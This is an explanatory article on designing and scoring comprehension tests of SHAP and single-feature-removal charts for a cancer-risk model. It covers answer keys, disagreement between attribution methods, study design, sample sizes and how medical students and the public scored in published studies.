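Both columns rank the features in the same order. They must when all the features raise the risk, because every removal starts from 31.9% and a lower probability always means lower log-odds. But the gaps between features are very different. The drop from removing difficulty swallowing is only 7% larger than the drop from removing age in percentage points, but 40% larger in log-odds. Removing difficulty swallowing leaves a risk of 1.1% and removing age leaves 3.2%, which is only 2.1 points higher but nearly three times the risk.

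Switching from percentage points to log-odds can change the ranking of features when one raises the risk and another lowers it. Suppose a patient has a 10% risk, and removing one feature would lower it to 2% while removing another would raise it to 20%. The second change is larger in percentage points (10 against 8), but the first is about twice as large in log-odds (1.69 against 0.81). SHAP rankings can change even when every feature raises the risk, because each SHAP value averages changes in the prediction from several starting points.

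Percentage points are better for testing clinicians, who work with thresholds such as 3%. But software often calculates SHAP values in log-odds, so the researcher has to check which scale the chart uses before comparing it with the answer key.

### Explanations that disagree with each other or with the model

This matters because attribution methods often give different answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 of them had often seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. Nearly all said they ignored differences in the size of the numbers, which they didn't consider comparable. They were bothered when the methods picked different top features, ranked them in a different order or disagreed about the direction of a feature's effect.

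The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets, none of them clinical. One described criminal defendants, with seven features each. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for several defendants, so a feature near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally worse on a credit dataset with twenty features. But on photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked image regions very similarly, with an average correlation of 0.90.

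Disagreement doesn't show that any method is wrong, since each may be measuring something different. Zhou and colleagues ran a more direct test, in which they knew what the model had to use. They took photographs of two similar bird species, shuffled the labels at random and altered every image that had one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of it. A model could then do well only by detecting the alteration. 70 of the 100 models they trained reached an accuracy above 95%.

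A good explanation of these models should have put almost all the attribution on the altered area. None of the five methods did so consistently. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of the attribution there when the area covered 40% of the image. A random heatmap would have put 40% there. The images were photographs, which are a much harder case than a chart of fifteen clinical features, but the result is a good reason to check an explanation against the model before taking an answer key from it.

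Bilodeau and colleagues proved that part of the problem is unavoidable. Their theorem covers methods whose contributions add up to the difference from the baseline and which, when a model simply adds up separate effects, give each feature a contribution that depends only on its own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both qualify. Now take two opposite ways in which a flexible model, such as a neural network, might behave near a patient. Perhaps its estimate rises with blood pressure, or perhaps it falls. For any attribution, there is a model of each kind that produces it. Someone who sees only the attribution can't do reliably better than guessing:

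$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Sensitivity and specificity are the chances of recognising each behaviour correctly, in the worst case over all such models. Flipping a coin also gives a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1. The proof works because these attributions depend partly on the model's output for inputs far from the patient's, which can change while its output for nearby inputs stays the same.

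A worst case may be rare in practice, so the researchers also trained ten neural networks on each of eight ordinary datasets. They changed one feature by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions could be used to predict how the output would change. Predictions based on SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. LIME and some other methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case did much better on some of the tabular datasets.

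The theorem is about small changes to a patient's feature values, whereas removing a feature means changing it all the way to its baseline value. The theorem is therefore more relevant to simulation questions, such as what would happen if Joyce smoked slightly less. For removal questions, the example with signs A, B and C is enough to show the problem.

In later work, Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could predict for other cases more than the prediction alone does. They proved that SHAP explanations are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative once the depth has a limit. Conclusions drawn from a chart are therefore better supported for a small, simple model than for a very complex one.

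Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a small example in which SHAP goes wrong. A model has two yes-or-no features. If the first is "yes", the output is 1 whatever the second is. If the first is "no", the output is 1.5 when the second is "yes" and −0.5 when it is "no". When both features are "yes", changing the first alters the output, but changing only the second does not. With all four combinations equally likely as the baseline, SHAP gives the first feature 0, because its effects of +0.25 and −0.25 cancel out, and gives the second 0.25. A doctor who used those values to answer a removal question would choose the second feature, which makes no difference to the output in this case.

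### The reply that SHAP answers a different question

Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct. The methods calculate different quantities from different assumptions, so people should expect them to disagree. On this view, SHAP is working as intended in the example with signs A, B and C, because it is meant to divide the 0.40 fairly among the three signs, not to predict the effect of removing one. It would be odd to give A and B nothing when together they produce most of the risk.

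This is a good defence of SHAP, but it doesn't help a researcher who has put a removal question beside a SHAP chart. If the chart and the question concern different quantities, the researcher has set the wrong question. A definition question suits a SHAP chart better. It asks what the chart's numbers mean, so its answer key can come from the explanation, whereas a question about what the model would do needs an answer key from the model.

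Zhou and colleagues accept that LIME and SHAP define attribution differently, but argue that either would give a bad explanation if it highlighted features the model completely ignores. Their results with altered photographs are hard to excuse as a difference in definitions.

A researcher may still want to ask removal questions beside a SHAP chart, perhaps because a hospital already uses one and doctors are likely to read it as showing what removing a feature would do. It then makes sense to mark every answer against both the chart's key and the model's. Doctors who match only the chart's key have read the chart correctly but drawn a conclusion it doesn't support, while those who match neither have probably misread it.

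### Building the key

The safest way to answer a removal question is to run the model itself. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly instead of relying on an attribution, although this can take a lot of computation when the question covers many possible changes. In one of their examples, detecting whether a model is sensitive to any of ten pixels takes roughly 20,000 runs. A removal question with a fixed baseline needs only one run for the patient and one for each feature, so Joyce's answer key takes seven runs.

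1. **Write the question in full.** It should specify the output, the baseline values, the scale, and whether features change singly or together. "Which one of these changes would move the estimated risk by the most percentage points?" is much clearer than "Which feature matters most?"
2. **Run the model on every altered patient.** Look for impossible combinations, and group the features that cause them. Try the code first on a model with known answers, such as the one with signs A, B and C.
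3. **Compare the result with the explanation.** If they give different answers, the question can't measure how well people read the chart. Replace it, or mark the answers against both keys.
4. **Drop near-ties.** There is no standard margin, so the researcher should choose one before seeing any answers.
5. **Repeat the calculation with a second reasonable baseline.** Keep the question only if the answer stays the same.

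The fourth step matters partly because the order of closely ranked features can change when a model is retrained. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when features are strongly related, no ranking can at once reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. In 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed, rankings changed when they retrained the same kind of model from a different random starting point. Two interchangeable features were equally likely to appear in either order. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging over at least 25 models and reporting ties as ties. Their rankings describe a feature's importance across all cases, not for one patient, but a hospital that retrains its model should still recompute the answer key.

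The fifth step identifies answers that depend on an arbitrary choice of baseline. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) warns that a feature that is relevant under one baseline can be less relevant, or even irrelevant, under another.

Joyce's case shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. With a baseline age of 40, difficulty swallowing leads age by only two percentage points, so a required margin of five would rule out asking for her top feature. Suppose the baseline is instead a healthy woman of 60. If each year of age adds the same amount of log-odds, which is a simplification, removing age would lower Joyce's estimate by about 10 points instead of 29, and age would drop from second place to fifth, just behind loss of appetite. The other removal values would stay the same, because those removals all leave her age at 65. Difficulty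 swallowing would still come first, now with a comfortable lead over indigestion. Smoking would be third, so a question asking for her top three features would fail the check.

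## Designing the study so that the score reflects the explanation

Even with a good question and a carefully computed answer key, clinicians may score well because they know medicine, not because they understand the explanation. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a qualitative study, cardiovascular clinicians commented on SHAP charts for a model's predictions. One of them expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, to matter most, and said the chart "matches what I would have guessed at first glance". That clinician could have named the top feature without looking at the chart. Another said they did not know what a SHAP value was, but might well have named the same feature.

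### Comparing answers with and without the explanation

The usual remedy is a no-explanation arm, a group of clinicians who see the same patients and predictions and answer the same questions, but don't get the chart. Suppose they answer 50% of the questions correctly, while clinicians with the chart answer 70% correctly. The chart then adds 20 percentage points. It could have added at most 50, so it achieved 40% of the possible gain:

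$$\frac{70 - 50}{100 - 50} = 0.40$$

It is best to report the gain both in percentage points and as a share of the possible gain. A rise from 90% to 95% is half of the possible gain but only 5 points, which a few lucky guesses could produce.

An average gain can also hide harm. If the chart leads clinicians to change 30 of every 100 answers from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong, the gain is 20 points, the same as if they had corrected 20 and made no new errors. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found some changes from right to wrong when volunteers predicted how a language model would answer yes-or-no questions. A few volunteers switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one after picking up on a persuasive but irrelevant detail in the model's explanation of an earlier answer.

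Asking the same people before and after they see the chart reveals such switches. A GP could rank Joyce Acorn's six features by their expected influence on QCancer's estimate, see the chart, and rank them again. If age rises from fifth place to second, matching the chart, the GP probably learned that from the chart. But people may also do better on a second attempt because they have had longer to think, or may stick to their first answer to avoid looking inconsistent. A comparison group that ranks the features twice without seeing the chart shows how much repetition changes the answers. Reversing the order for half the GPs doesn't work with the same patient, because they can't forget the chart after seeing it.

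People may also try harder or feel more confident just because they see a chart. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that almost any explanation that isn't obviously false will satisfy users more than no explanation, and calls for a tougher comparison. One option is a placebo, which looks like an explanation but contains nothing useful. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared groups given no explanation, a placebo or an explanation they could act on, in a task about choosing the best age to claim US Social Security benefits. For Joyce, a placebo could be an alphabetical list of the features that QCancer uses. A chart with its bars shuffled would be a bad placebo, because it would mislead people and make the real chart look better than it is.

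Many studies lack these comparisons. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607 papers on explainable AI that included user studies and found that most of the studies were hard to reproduce, lacked a baseline or placebo comparison, and were far removed from real users and working conditions. They concluded that researchers in the field don't know how much their explanation methods are worth. They called for higher standards in user studies, more recognition for good ones, and less reliance on tests that involve no people. Such tests are the norm. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory reviewed 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that only 126 (0.7%) specifically discussed validating their methods with people.

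The QCancer study also lacked a no-explanation arm, since Rago and colleagues set out to compare SHAP with single-feature removal. This matters little for their definition question, which makes no sense without an explanation. But it means their attention check can't show how many participants would have named the top feature without seeing an explanation.

### Choosing patients whose predictions surprise doctors

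A no-explanation arm measures the effect of prior knowledge, and choosing cases carefully reduces it. Some researchers have removed that effect altogether. Baer and colleagues used peaks and valleys that had no meaning outside their experiment. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) had people diagnose extraterrestrials with imaginary traits such as a glow. They presented each explanation as advice from an "alien researcher" so that opinions about AI wouldn't affect the answers.

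Realistic patients suit a test of clinicians better than aliens, because a GP's medical knowledge affects how they read a chart. A GP might take the bar for difficulty swallowing to show a cause of cancer, for example, but would have no such beliefs about an alien's glow. It is better to choose patients for whom the model relies on something doctors don't expect, such as a man whose age raises his estimate more than a striking symptom does. Doctors who answer from medical knowledge will then usually be wrong. To find such patients, a researcher can ask a dozen doctors to name the likely top feature for many patients without showing them the charts, and keep the patients for whom few of the doctors are right.

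The test should also include some ordinary patients, or participants will learn that the obvious answer is never right. It makes sense to report scores for the ordinary and surprising cases separately. The surprising cases have to come from the model's real behaviour, because using a falsified chart would test whether clinicians believe false information.

Prior knowledge also limits how much an explanation can help. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) grouped participants by how well they knew the problems an AI was advising them on. People who could solve a problem themselves judged the AI's answer most accurately when they saw only its solution, while people who had no idea how to solve it did much better with explanations. Participants were spotting wrong answers rather than reading charts, but something similar could happen in a mixed group of clinicians.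 If specialists gain little because they already know most of the answers, the group's average could hide a large gain among junior doctors.

### Guessing rates and partial credit

Someone who picks one feature out of six at random is right 1 time in 6, or about 17%. The rate for a definition question with four options is 25%. When the question asks for the top three of ten features, there are 120 possible sets, and a guesser picks exactly the right one 1 time in 120. But the same guesser gets an average of 0.9 features right, because each of the three picks has a 3 in 10 chance of being in the correct set:

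$$\binom{10}{3} = 120, \qquad 3 \times \frac{3}{10} = 0.9$$

| Correct features out of three | Chance for a guesser |
|---|---|
| None | 29.2% |
| One | 52.5% |
| Two | 17.5% |
| All three | 0.8% |

What counts as a good result therefore depends heavily on the scoring rule. Suppose a GP names difficulty swallowing, indigestion and smoking as the top three features on Joyce's single-feature-removal chart. The right answer is difficulty swallowing, age and indigestion. Exact-set scoring gives the GP zero, because one feature is wrong. Overlap scoring gives two out of three, or 67%. Overlap scoring is more lenient, but its scores are easier to misread because the average score from guessing depends on the number of features. A guesser would average 50% with Joyce's six features and 30% with ten.

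Rank scoring also takes order into account. One common measure, Spearman's correlation, uses the gap *d* between each feature's place in the GP's ranking and its place in the answer key, for *n* features:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A perfect ranking scores 1, a fully reversed one scores −1, and random rankings average 0. If the GP swaps age and indigestion but ranks the other four features correctly, the score is 0.94. Swapping loss of appetite and BMI at the bottom gives the same score, although a mistake near the top is usually more serious. The researcher also has to specify whether to rank by the size of the effect alone. If features that lower risk count as negative, a strongly protective feature belongs at the bottom instead of near the top.

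Clinicians who guess favour features they know to be medically important, and on a chart with the longest bar at the top, they may choose the first feature. Listing the answer options in random order makes that shortcut harder. The score expected from guessing evenly among the options is still a useful reference point, but a study arm with no explanation gives a more realistic one.

Looking at the spread of scores also helps. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, some people who saw fully correct heatmaps scored very high, while others did little better than guessing. A guesser has only about a 1 in 170 chance of getting at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, so the people who scored that high had almost certainly learned something. If a hospital saw the same pattern, it would have to find out why one group of clinicians couldn't use the chart at all.

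### How many clinicians, and how many cases each

Forty clinicians who each answer questions about eight patients give 320 answers, but these are not 320 separate pieces of evidence. A clinician who misunderstands the chart will probably get several of the eight wrong for the same reason. The within-person correlation measures how alike one person's answers are. At 0, they are no more alike than answers from different people, and at 1, the first answer is enough to predict the other seven.

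The design effect shows how much this reduces the value of the data. For *m* cases per clinician and a within-person correlation *r*:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)r = 1 + 7 \times 0.2 = 2.4$$

The 320 answers therefore carry about as much information as 133 independent ones (320 ÷ 2.4). If 70% are correct, the 95% interval runs from roughly 62% to 78%. Treating all 320 as independent would give an interval of 65% to 75%, which is too narrow.

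Rago and colleagues also assumed a correlation of 0.2 when they calculated the smallest difference their study could detect. Their participants judged two patients with each kind of explanation, so the design effect was only 1.2. The assumption seems reasonable, because the spread of scores among people with fully correct heatmaps in Baer and colleagues' experiment implies a correlation of about 0.22. The correlation was close to zero in the group with the worst heatmaps, as one would expect if nearly everyone was guessing.

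Adding clinicians helps much more than adding cases. Eighty clinicians with four cases each also give 320 answers, but these are equivalent to 200 independent ones instead of 133. With 40 clinicians, that figure could not exceed 200, however many cases each one judged. The loss is greatest when a small panel judges many cases. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a study of a prostate cancer model, six clinicians each reviewed 36 patients. If each clinician's answers had a correlation of 0.2, the 216 answers would be equivalent to 27 independent ones.

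Comparing two arms takes even more people. If 40 clinicians without the chart score 50% and another 40 with it score 70%, the interval around the 20-point gain runs from about 8 to 32 points. The chart almost certainly helps, but the benefit could be small or large.

Baer and colleagues planned their sample size in advance, but it was too small to settle one comparison. They recruited about 50 people per group, expecting scores to have a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, and decided beforehand that a difference of 10 points, or two more errors in 20 curves, would matter. With fully correct heatmaps, the standard deviation was 24 points, because people either did very well or barely beat chance. Moving the heatmaps slightly, so that 85% of the highlighted area was correct, lowered the average score by 6.6 points. The interval ran from a drop of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7, so they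 called the result inconclusive.

Studies with clinicians are often far smaller. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. They rated studies with fewer than 10 clinicians at high risk of bias and those with 10 to 19 at moderate risk at best, though they admitted that these thresholds were somewhat arbitrary. Even 20 clinicians would be few for a comprehension test, because with eight cases each and the same correlation, a score of 70% would have an interval from 59% to 81%.

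The analysis should take account of repeated answers too. A mixed-effects regression does this by giving each clinician, and each patient, a separate adjustment:

$$\text{log-odds of a correct answer} = a + b\,(\text{chart shown}) + u_{\text{clinician}} + v_{\text{patient}}$$

*b* is the effect of the chart, *u* is higher for clinicians who tend to do well, and *v* is higher for patients who make the questions easier. Without *v*, the result strictly applies only to the patients in the test, and one very easy case could have too much influence. Rago and colleagues adjusted for both participants and patients when analysing ratings of understanding and trust, but only for participants when analysing correct answers. Leaving out *v* is less of a problem for their definition question, which had the same wording for every patient.

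### Recruitment, training and timing

The safest choice is to recruit the people who will use the tool, from more than one hospital, since colleagues often share training and habits. Specialists usually have more prior knowledge and so less to gain from a chart, while nurses may be the first to see a warning on a hospital ward. Medical students are easier to recruit than doctors. Rago and colleagues recruited students through university mailing lists and gave each one a £10 voucher, but the students' average age was 22, and the researchers acknowledged that the findings may not apply to experienced practitioners. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians from a single institution rated the SHAP explanations, with average ratings between 3.60 and 4.60. The researchers warned that larger panels would have to confirm the result.

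Training can change the score as much as the chart does. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, the axis labels and units confused some clinicians until they received a brief explanation. In the prostate cancer study, clinicians watched a 10-minute video and then answered ten questions, some of them about how to read a SHAP bar plot, with feedback on their mistakes. If clinicians score well after such a lesson, the result is evidence for the chart and the lesson together, so a hospital that gives its staff only the chart shouldn't expect the same score. Both arms also need the same general training about the model, or the comparison will partly measure the difference in training.

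Many researchers check that participants have understood the instructions and exclude those who haven't. This is risky when the study is meant to measure understanding. Nofshin and colleagues recruited 287 people, and only 156 passed the comprehension checks. One check asked which measurement would have the biggest effect on an alien's health according to the explanation, which is much like asking a GP for the longest bar on Joyce's chart. Excluding those who failed was reasonable for comparing explanations among people who could read them, but in a test of clinicians it would remove many of the failures the researcher wants to count. The main result should therefore include everyone, with a second score for those who passed.

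Clinicians improve with practice and get tired, so each should see the patients in a different random order. The cases should be equally difficult in every arm. Rago and colleagues divided theirs into matched sets of low-risk and high-risk cases and spread these evenly across participants. A clinician who sees some cases with charts and others without should do the cases without charts first, because the charts reveal how the model works.

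Time limits are worth using if clinicians will be in a hurry when they use the tool, because a chart that doctors can read correctly in five minutes might still confuse them in a busy clinic. Nofshin and colleagues set an overall limit for one version of their task and displayed a recommended time for each question. In this version, none of the five differences they had predicted between explanations was clear across all participants. Among the better-scoring half, explanations that mentioned fewer features did better than fuller ones. If there is no limit, the researcher should at least record how long people take.

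### Whether simulated respondents can replace clinicians

Clinicians are expensive and hard to recruit, so researchers have tried using software in place of human participants. Nofshin and colleagues simulated a user with a decision tree limited to two levels of yes-or-no tests, because they assumed people would struggle to learn anything deeper in one session. The tree learned each task from 10 examples with explanations, then answered 30 questions. It did better with one kind of explanation than another in 17 comparisons, and the researchers checked whether people did too.

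Seven of the 17 differences held across all 156 participants, and 13 held among the better-scoring half. None went clearly in the opposite direction. This is a fairly good result for narrowing down candidate explanations. But with only about ten people in each group, the study may have missed some real differences, and picking out the best performers afterwards probably makes the simulation look better. The researchers also checked only which explanation worked better, so the simulated score itself could be far from what people would get. They did not test any of this on clinicians.

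Language models are a more flexible substitute, but the evidence for them is mixed. In Hong and Roth's experiment, explanations raised the accuracy of a stronger language model by an average of about 15 percentage points and that of a weaker one by about 30. The accuracy of the 28 human volunteers, who answered a subset of the questions, rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could be due to chance, but their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. A researcher who tested only language models would have greatly overestimated how much the explanations helped people.

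A later paper by Hong and Roth, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), tested feature attributions put into words, which are closer to charts like Joyce's. A language model predicted how other models would answer 1,204 questions about passages of text. Naming the sentence that had most influenced a model's earlier answer raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points. Naming individual words made almost no difference. A second language model gave a similar overall pattern, but no people took part, and Hong and Roth say that how closely such results match human understanding is an open question.

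*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) used 14 models in place of the participants in five user studies of explanations. How well the results agreed with the human findings varied by model and by task, so good agreement in one study isn't enough to justify replacing people with that model in the next.

The comparisons with clinicians are even less conclusive. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), four specialists with at least ten years' experience compared pairs of explanations for 50 cases, as a language model had done. They judged, among other things, which explanation was more faithful to the model. Agreement between the language model and the specialists was close to chance, but so was agreement among the specialists on two of the three criteria, and it was low on the third. There was therefore hardly any consistent human judgment to compare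 the language model's answers with. Comprehension questions with a computed answer key would allow a much clearer comparison.

Language models do better at reproducing what doctors already believe. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026), seven models played 137 physicians and ranked preventive services. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.83 with those of real physicians. The study didn't test whether models can read explanations, but it suggests that a model could help predict which features doctors will expect to matter, and so help find patients whose explanations would surprise them. A few real doctors would still have to check the patients chosen.

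It is probably harder to simulate how a particular group misreads a chart. A language model prompted to answer as a nurse who has never heard of SHAP values may still answer using the textbook definition. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes earlier work in which only one of the models tested reproduced the simple, expected result that economists are less affected than lay people by how a question is framed.

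*UnexpectedParrots* itself uses language models more modestly, in a way that suits comprehension tests well. The models answer a draft questionnaire as different kinds of people, and the researchers read the models' reasoning to check that it interprets the questions as intended. If a simulated GP takes "removing" Joyce's age to mean leaving the box blank instead of changing it to 40, real GPs might do the same, and the researcher can fix the wording before they take the test.

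## What clinicians and medical students have scored

The QCancer study gives the most detailed scores for charts like Joyce Acorn's. Its participants were members of the public and medical students. Most could name the top feature, but few could say what its number meant. Researchers who have studied practising clinicians have mostly asked them how well they felt they understood an explanation, rather than testing whether they did.

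### The GP studies that came first

Rago and colleagues followed up two studies of British GPs. The first, *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* (Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi, 2022), gave 157 GPs 20 written cases of patients with possible symptoms of bowel cancer. The GPs estimated each patient's risk and rated how inclined they were to refer. They then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise both answers. The researchers didn't tell them which algorithm it was, but Rago and colleagues identify it as QCancer. Half of the GPs also received information about the algorithm's development and accuracy.

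The GPs changed their inclination to refer 26% of the time but reversed their decision only 3% of the time, or about 94 times in 3,140 decisions if every GP completed every case. The changes brought decisions closer to clinical guidelines. According to *Ethical and legal implications of implementing risk algorithms for early detection*, GPs were reluctant to withhold a referral when the algorithm gave a low risk, and they were more likely to change their minds if they had first underestimated the risk than if they had overestimated it.

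In the second study, Pálfi and co-workers added an explanation, a simple bar chart of how much weight the model gave to each of the patient's features, based on its regression coefficients. The chart didn't increase the GPs' trust in the algorithm or their use of it, and the researchers speculated that the GPs had found the chart hard to understand.

That is plausible, but a GP can also understand a chart and ignore it. In *Determinants of Physicians' Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm*, Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025) build on earlier evidence that a doctor's inclination to refer is fairly stable. They asked 200 GPs about their values and attitudes, including how readily they accepted false alarms, to see whether these predicted referrals. A GP who would much rather send a healthy patient for tests than miss a cancer may have little use for a bar chart,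 however clear it is. Only a comprehension test could show whether poor understanding was the obstacle.

Rago and colleagues tested understanding of these explanations in final samples of 94 members of the public, recruited online, and 69 medical students. They did not test GPs. Most participants were unfamiliar with medical algorithms (85% of the public and 59% of the students), and only two people in each group had ever used one.

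### Naming the top feature

Each participant judged four invented patients, two with a SHAP chart and two with single-feature removal. In each pair, one patient's risk was below the 3% referral threshold and the other's was higher. Half of the participants saw the removal values as a chart, and the other half saw them as a list of sentences, such as "indigestion increased this risk by 22.111%". The researchers didn't write a text version of the SHAP explanation because they couldn't find a short one that was both faithful and readable.

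After reading each explanation, participants typed in the feature it showed as most important. Among the students, 86% were right for at least three of their four patients, compared with 72% of the members of the public. The 72% seems to be calculated with five people who got all four wrong and whom the researchers then excluded. Without them, it would be about 76%.

These are good scores. Each explanation displayed six features, and someone picking one at random each time would be right for at least three of the four patients only 1.6% of the time. The study had no arm without explanations, so it can't show how much medical knowledge contributed to the scores, but most members of the public also got at least three right with less medical knowledge.

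Still, about one student in seven and more than a quarter of the public got at least two of the four wrong, even though the answer was on the screen. Some may have been careless, since this was an online survey with a fixed payment. Others may have typed the feature they personally considered most important. A hospital shouldn't assume that all staff will read even the longest bar correctly.

### Choosing the right definition

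The harder question came on a new page. Participants had to say what a feature's percentage in the explanation meant, and chose from the same four options each time:

- the change in predicted risk when the feature moves to its baseline value, which is correct for single-feature removal
- a representative importance of the feature's value, based on different combinations of the other features' values, which is correct for SHAP
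- the portion of the predicted risk that belongs to the feature
- the risk that the model predicts, on average, for patients who share that value

Rago and colleagues combined the chart and text versions of single-feature removal for this question, because the correct definition was the same for both. They report the results as odds, meaning the number of correct answers for each wrong one. Someone guessing among four options gets one right for every three wrong, so the odds are 1/3. That is a success rate of 25%, not 33%. To convert odds to a percentage:

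$$\text{share correct} = \frac{\text{odds}}{1 + \text{odds}}, \qquad \text{for example} \quad \frac{0.64}{1.64} = 39\%$$

| Group and explanation | Odds | Estimated share correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, SHAP | 0.46 | 32% | 19% to 43% |
| Public, single-feature removal | 0.31 | 24% | 9% to 38% |
| Students, SHAP | 0.32 | 24% | 11% to 47% |
| Students, single-feature removal | 0.64 | 39% | 28% to 52% |
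| Guessing | 0.33 | 25% | |

Only the students' score for single-feature removal was reliably better than guessing, and the bottom of its interval is just three points above 25%.

The percentages are rough because the odds behind them come from a regression that allows for differences between people. They describe a typical participant, and the raw share of correct answers was probably somewhat closer to 50%. The gap between the students' two scores is also weak evidence of a real difference. When the researchers analysed all the students' answers together, the odds of a correct answer were 1.27 times as high for removal as for SHAP, with an interval from 0.76 to 2.13. If students had scored 30% with SHAP, that ratio would put them at 35% with removal, with an interval from 25% to 48%. The corresponding ratio for the public was 1.14, slightly in favour of removal, even though the separate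 estimates in the table favour SHAP. The study therefore doesn't show that either kind of explanation is easier to define.

How many students actually knew what the removal values meant? If some knew and everyone else guessed evenly, the score can be corrected for guessing:

$$\frac{0.39 - 0.25}{1 - 0.25} = 0.19$$

That would be about one student in five, with a range of 3% to 36% based on the interval around the score. If the students who didn't know had a firm misconception instead of guessing, none of the correct answers were lucky and the best estimate rises to 39%. Either way, most of these students could find the most important feature without knowing what its number meant.

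Even one in five may be an overestimate. Both explanations came with the same answer options, so an answer that was right for one was wrong for the other. If 39% of students chose "the change in predicted risk" whichever explanation they had just seen, and 24% always chose "a representative importance", the scores would match the table even though nobody had told the two explanations apart. Ruling this out requires checking how often people chose the removal definition after seeing a SHAP chart. The published results don't include that breakdown, which would be more informative than the overall score.

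The test may also have been too harsh, because participants answered on a separate page from the explanation and had to remember its wording. But they saw the same question four times, and after the first patient they could have guessed that it was coming.

A more serious problem is that one of the wrong options is nearly right for SHAP. Joyce's SHAP values add up to almost all of her 31.9% predicted risk, because the baseline patient's risk is very low. A student who called each value a "portion of the predicted risk" was therefore right about something in the chart but got no credit. The correct option is also so vague that a statistician might hesitate over it. For these reasons, the SHAP score probably understates what people understood. The nearly right option doesn't explain the removal score, because Joyce's removal values add up to far more than her risk and so can't be portions of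 it.

Rago and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have been too hard, which would leave everyone near the bottom of the scale and hide any real difference between the explanations. But they also point out that the descriptions were simple, and that people's failure to recognise them is a reason to doubt how well they understand feature attributions. This seems right for single-feature removal, because the text above the chart described the percentage as the change in predicted risk if the feature went to its baseline value, and the correct option gave almost the same description.

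### What a GP can do with half the answer

The same students, looking at the same explanations, could therefore be reported as 86% successful or as little better than guessing. The relevant figure depends on what a doctor would use the chart for.

Knowing the top feature is enough for a quick check on the model, even if the GP doesn't know what 30.8 means. A GP who sees that Joyce's estimate depends mainly on her difficulty swallowing can confirm that she has that symptom and that it is a sensible reason to worry. If the top feature were irrelevant or a data-entry mistake, the GP could discount the estimate. The doctors whom Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed in Toronto mostly wanted to know which features had led to a prediction, so knowing the top feature would give them much of what they asked for.

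The number becomes dangerous when a doctor uses it for something else. A GP who believes the last of the four options, that the number is the average risk for a patient with that value, will look at Joyce's chart and conclude that people who have difficulty swallowing have about a 31% chance of this cancer. The next patient with that symptom might be 40 and otherwise well. QCancer would give a 40-year-old with all of Joyce's symptoms and her smoking habit a risk of 3.2%, so this patient's risk is presumably lower. The GP would overestimate it by a factor of about ten, despite having correctly named the top feature on Joyce's chart.

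A doctor with the "portion" reading makes a quieter mistake, and might tell Joyce that her age and smoking hardly affected her estimate.

Someone who gets a definition wrong may still be able to use an explanation, though. In Baer and colleagues' experiment with wiggly curves, some people predicted the classifier's output well but couldn't state its rule. A medical student might be able to say what would happen to Joyce's estimate if she didn't have indigestion, and still choose the wrong sentence from a list. Rago and colleagues didn't ask anyone to predict the effect of a change, so we can't tell from their study how common that is.

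### How well people thought they understood

Before the definition question, participants had rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood each explanation. The average ratings were middling to fairly high:

| Explanation | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Single-feature removal, chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
| Single-feature removal, text | 6.55 | 6.73 |

A rating of 6.8 out of 10 isn't equivalent to 68% correct, so one kind of score can't be subtracted from the other. But people who felt they understood most of an explanation might be expected to pick its definition out of four options more than a quarter or two fifths of the time.

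Both groups also rated single-feature removal about half a point easier to understand than SHAP and trusted it about 0.4 points more, although they did not score higher with it on the test. A developer who had only the ratings would conclude that people understand removal values better. Much of the preference seems to have come from the text version. The public rated it about a point higher than a chart showing the same numbers, though the students rated the two about equally. The researchers combined the chart and text versions when they scored the definitions, so the test scores don't show whether people who preferred the text also understood it better.

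Hase and Bansal similarly found in 2020 that undergraduates' ratings of an explanation didn't predict whether they answered correctly. Rago and colleagues cite a study by Nagendran and co-workers, who found no correlation between how well intensive care doctors said they understood an explanation and how much it affected what they did. That study compared ratings with behaviour rather than test scores, but it is another reason not to treat a rating as a measure of comprehension.

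### Ratings from nurses and doctors

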